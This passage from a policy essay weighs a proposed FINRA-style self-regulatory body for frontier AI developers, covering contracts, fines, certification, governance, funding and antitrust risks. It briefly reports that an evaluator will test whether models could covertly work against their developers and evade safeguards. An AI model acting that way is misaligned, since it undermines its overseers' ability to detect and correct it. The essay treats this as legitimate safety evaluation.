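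In 2021 FINRA imposed its largest penalty up to then, fining the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordering it to pay customers about $12.6 million, over failures that included system outages and misleading information. The fine alone was about 6 per cent of the parent company's revenue in the previous year, twice the percentage that the EU's AI Act allows. In 2025 FINRA fined Robinhood another $26 million, partly for weak controls against money laundering, and ordered it to pay customers $3.75 million. The second case shows that a large fine doesn't guarantee good conduct afterwards, but Robinhood could not avoid either penalty by resigning its membership and continuing as a broker.

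FINRA and its predecessor also failed to uncover Bernard Madoff's fraud, although his brokerage had belonged to them for decades and he had held senior positions in the industry's self-regulation. The SEC missed it too, despite several direct warnings, so the case isn't good evidence that a public agency would have done better.

### What companies could do by contract

The three companies could copy a good deal of this without a law, by signing a contract with SAFA and one another.

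| Part of FINRA | What a contract could create | What would still need a law |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | An invitation to join | A ban on selling frontier models without joining |
| Rules | Duties for members | Duties for everyone else, and approval by a public agency |
| Examinations | Access to models and records | Access that a company can't end by leaving |
| Fines | Payments that members agree to in advance | Penalties for companies that never agreed |
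| Expulsion | Loss of membership and its benefits | Loss of the right to sell models |

OpenAI has already arranged examinations by contract, signing agreements in November for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to study its models and safeguards from the inside. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can get source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. The agreements allow deeper access than many regulators have, but OpenAI signed them under political pressure, and a company that grants access voluntarily can usually decline to renew it.

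Fines are possible too. Suppose each member deposited $500 million and forfeited it for releasing an AI model without the agreed tests. This would raise the loss from a breach, *L* in the model of a signing firm, without any legislation. A company that expected to break the rule could resign first, so the contract would need a long notice period, such as 12 months, to prevent it from leaving the week before a launch. None of the public accounts of SAFA mentions deposits or notice periods, and Stan writes that its enforcement powers remain unspecified.

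Compulsory membership is the part of the FINRA model that companies can't safely copy. If they tried to approximate it by persuading cloud providers and chip makers not to supply non-members, they would be organizing a group boycott of competitors, which US antitrust law generally forbids. The discount rule of 1938 also put pressure on non-members, but Congress had expressly permitted it.

A bank or a government department could apply milder pressure by buying AI only from SAFA's members, and a state could do so by referring to SAFA's standards in its laws. Illinois will require annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. If Illinois accepted SAFA's qualifications for auditors, those private standards would gain legal weight, though SAFA would gain no powers of its own.

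### Certification in return for legal protection

Under California's SB 813, as first drafted in 2025, the state's Attorney General would license private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to set safety standards and certify the developers that met them. Certification would be voluntary, but as an incentive, certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage that their AI had caused. The Attorney General would supervise the certifiers and could withdraw their licences.

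In the model, this protection raises the benefit of signing, *B*, and could be very valuable to a company that expects expensive lawsuits. It would also give the certifier real influence, because a company that lost its certificate would lose the protection.

But this benefit may leave an injured person without compensation, because a certificate could defeat a claim that would otherwise have succeeded. The arrangement is fair only if the standards prevent more harm than the lost lawsuits would have. Competition between certifiers could make that less likely. If one requires two months of testing and another two weeks, developers have a reason to choose the second. The Attorney General would then have to notice that the second certifier's standards were too weak, which takes technical expertise that few state offices have.

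### Who should run the body and pay for it

FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members. Hassabis told Axios that he wants a similar board for AI, with an independent majority that includes Turing Award winners and other credentialed experts. In his published essay, however, he promises only that the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests that the board's composition may be the most consequential choice, because the board would both write and enforce the rules.

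A formal majority of public members may not be enough. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns of "composition drift", in which public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest. Few AI experts have no connection to the leading companies. Barnes and Christiano, for example, are both reportedly under consideration as SAFA's scientific adviser. Barnes's organisation has an agreement to assess OpenAI, and Christiano is on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both have strong reputations for independent work on AI safety, and excluding everyone like them would leave a much weaker field of candidates. It would be more practical to publish such connections and keep people out of decisions about companies they are tied to.

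A chief executive whom three companies can dismiss at will is going to find it hard to announce that one of them has failed a test. A fixed term of several years, with dismissal only by the independent members and only for misconduct, would help. The chairs who drafted the EU's AI code had considerable freedom partly because the companies had not appointed them.

Funding raises the same problem. Testing needs expensive computers and people whom AI companies also want to hire, so Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares this to credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis after taking fees from the issuers they rated. It proposes that neutral funders pay for defining "safe" and "tested", while companies pay for shared testing equipment. This division is sensible, although whoever controls the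 equipment can still influence which tests are affordable.

An alternative is a compulsory levy that no company can reduce when it dislikes a result. FINRA can rely on its members' fees because membership is mandatory. SAFA would depend on three large contributors, and its budget might fall by a third if one of them left.

The article also points out that SAFA would have early access to every leading model, which would make it a prime target for spies. Some of its findings would be dangerous to publish. SAFA would therefore have to keep more secrets than FINRA does while asking the public to trust it.

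### The cartel objection

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. eNCA quotes him as saying that he doesn't object to guardrails but is concerned about "who writes them" and whose interests they protect. Cohere is a smaller competitor, so he has an interest in the outcome, but the concern is reasonable. If a required test cost, hypothetically, $20 million per model, OpenAI could easily afford it, but a small developer might give up.

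Hassabis replies that models below the frontier would be exempt. The exemption helps only if the companies with the most to gain don't decide where the frontier begins. The rules may favour outsiders at first. According to 李, Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to face the first round of assessments, so the three founders would bear costs that their competitors avoided. Gomez's objection would be much stronger if governments or large customers later insisted on membership.

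Cooperation among the leading developers is also legally risky. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports on a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow improvements in their products. Amodei had acknowledged that coordinating the pace of development might breach antitrust law and that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver". The newsletter suggests that the White House accord, in which companies promise to meet regularly and set standards, could work as such a waiver.

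That seems optimistic. The accord may signal that the administration won't sue, but private plaintiffs can still bring antitrust cases, and a political declaration doesn't change the law they rely on. The risk also depends on what the companies agree to do. Agreeing on a shared method for testing whether a model can design a weapon resembles ordinary standard-setting, but an agreement not to release a more capable model before July restricts supply, even if the motive is safety. So the slowdown that Hassabis mentions is the function that most needs a law.

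A 2004 US act gives standards bodies some protection. Courts must weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition, and a body that has notified the authorities can avoid triple damages. To qualify, the body must be open, balance the interests involved, allow appeals and work by consensus. Three companies writing rules in private would probably not qualify, and the act doesn't protect the companies that take part in a body that does. Opening the drafting to competitors and civil society would reduce the legal risk and answer part of Gomez's complaint, but it would also slow the work.

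These safeguards are meant to stop volunteers from using a standards body's authority for commercial advantage. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable for the acts of volunteers on one of its committees, including an employee of a dominant manufacturer. They had used an official interpretation of its boiler code to cast doubt on a new competitor's safety device. The society was liable even though it had not intended to harm anyone, because it had given people with commercial interests the authority to speak in its name.

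Public supervision offers stronger protection from antitrust law. In 1975 the Supreme Court refused to apply antitrust law to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions because Congress had put the SEC in charge of supervising them. SAFA's founders lost a possible antitrust defence, as well as a source of power, when they gave up federal oversight.

### Would a FINRA for AI be lawful, and would it be enough?

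WLF (2026), a legal advocacy group, argues that the FINRA model is unconstitutional because FINRA enforces federal law through people who were not properly appointed to public office, and that Congress therefore can't create an equivalent for AI. The courts have not gone that far. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC could review the decision, but it left the broader challenge open. An AI law could address the court's concern by letting a public agency review any order that keeps a model off the market before the order takes effect. WLF's objection has little force against a SAFA based purely on contracts, because it would exercise no government power.

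The Lawfare analysis proposes building a supervisor around CAISI's testing staff and keeping it in the Commerce Department, apart from the office that develops technical standards. But it warns that without truly independent agencies, any supervisor will follow the party in power. An administration could approve weak rules because it dislikes regulation, or hold up a company's models because it dislikes the company. Critics quoted by TechCentral worry that Washington would keep its power to switch models off and only gain an easier way to use it. Hassabis also doesn't explain how a US body would get Chinese developers to submit their models.

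Other critics think self-regulation is too weak. David Robinson, who recently left a senior position on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that letting companies police themselves was "no substitute for hard law" (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, 2026). He pointed out that new models now arrive within weeks of each other. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for binding international rules, arguing that technology leaders can't be trusted to keep their pledges.

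Supporters can use Robinson's point about speed to make their own case. A legislature can't revise a technical test every quarter, but a specialist body could keep the tests current while a law required companies to pass them. This is a good argument for the version Hassabis first proposed, but a weaker one for the version now being planned, because a company could fail an up-to-date test and still release its model.

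Altman thinks the leading developers should create the body even if the government won't support it. That could help prepare for a later law, which would be easier to write if reliable tests and trained auditors already existed, but it could also reduce the pressure to pass one. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by setting up a new organisation. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would have required independent audits, incident reports or testing before release, but none had become law by late November.
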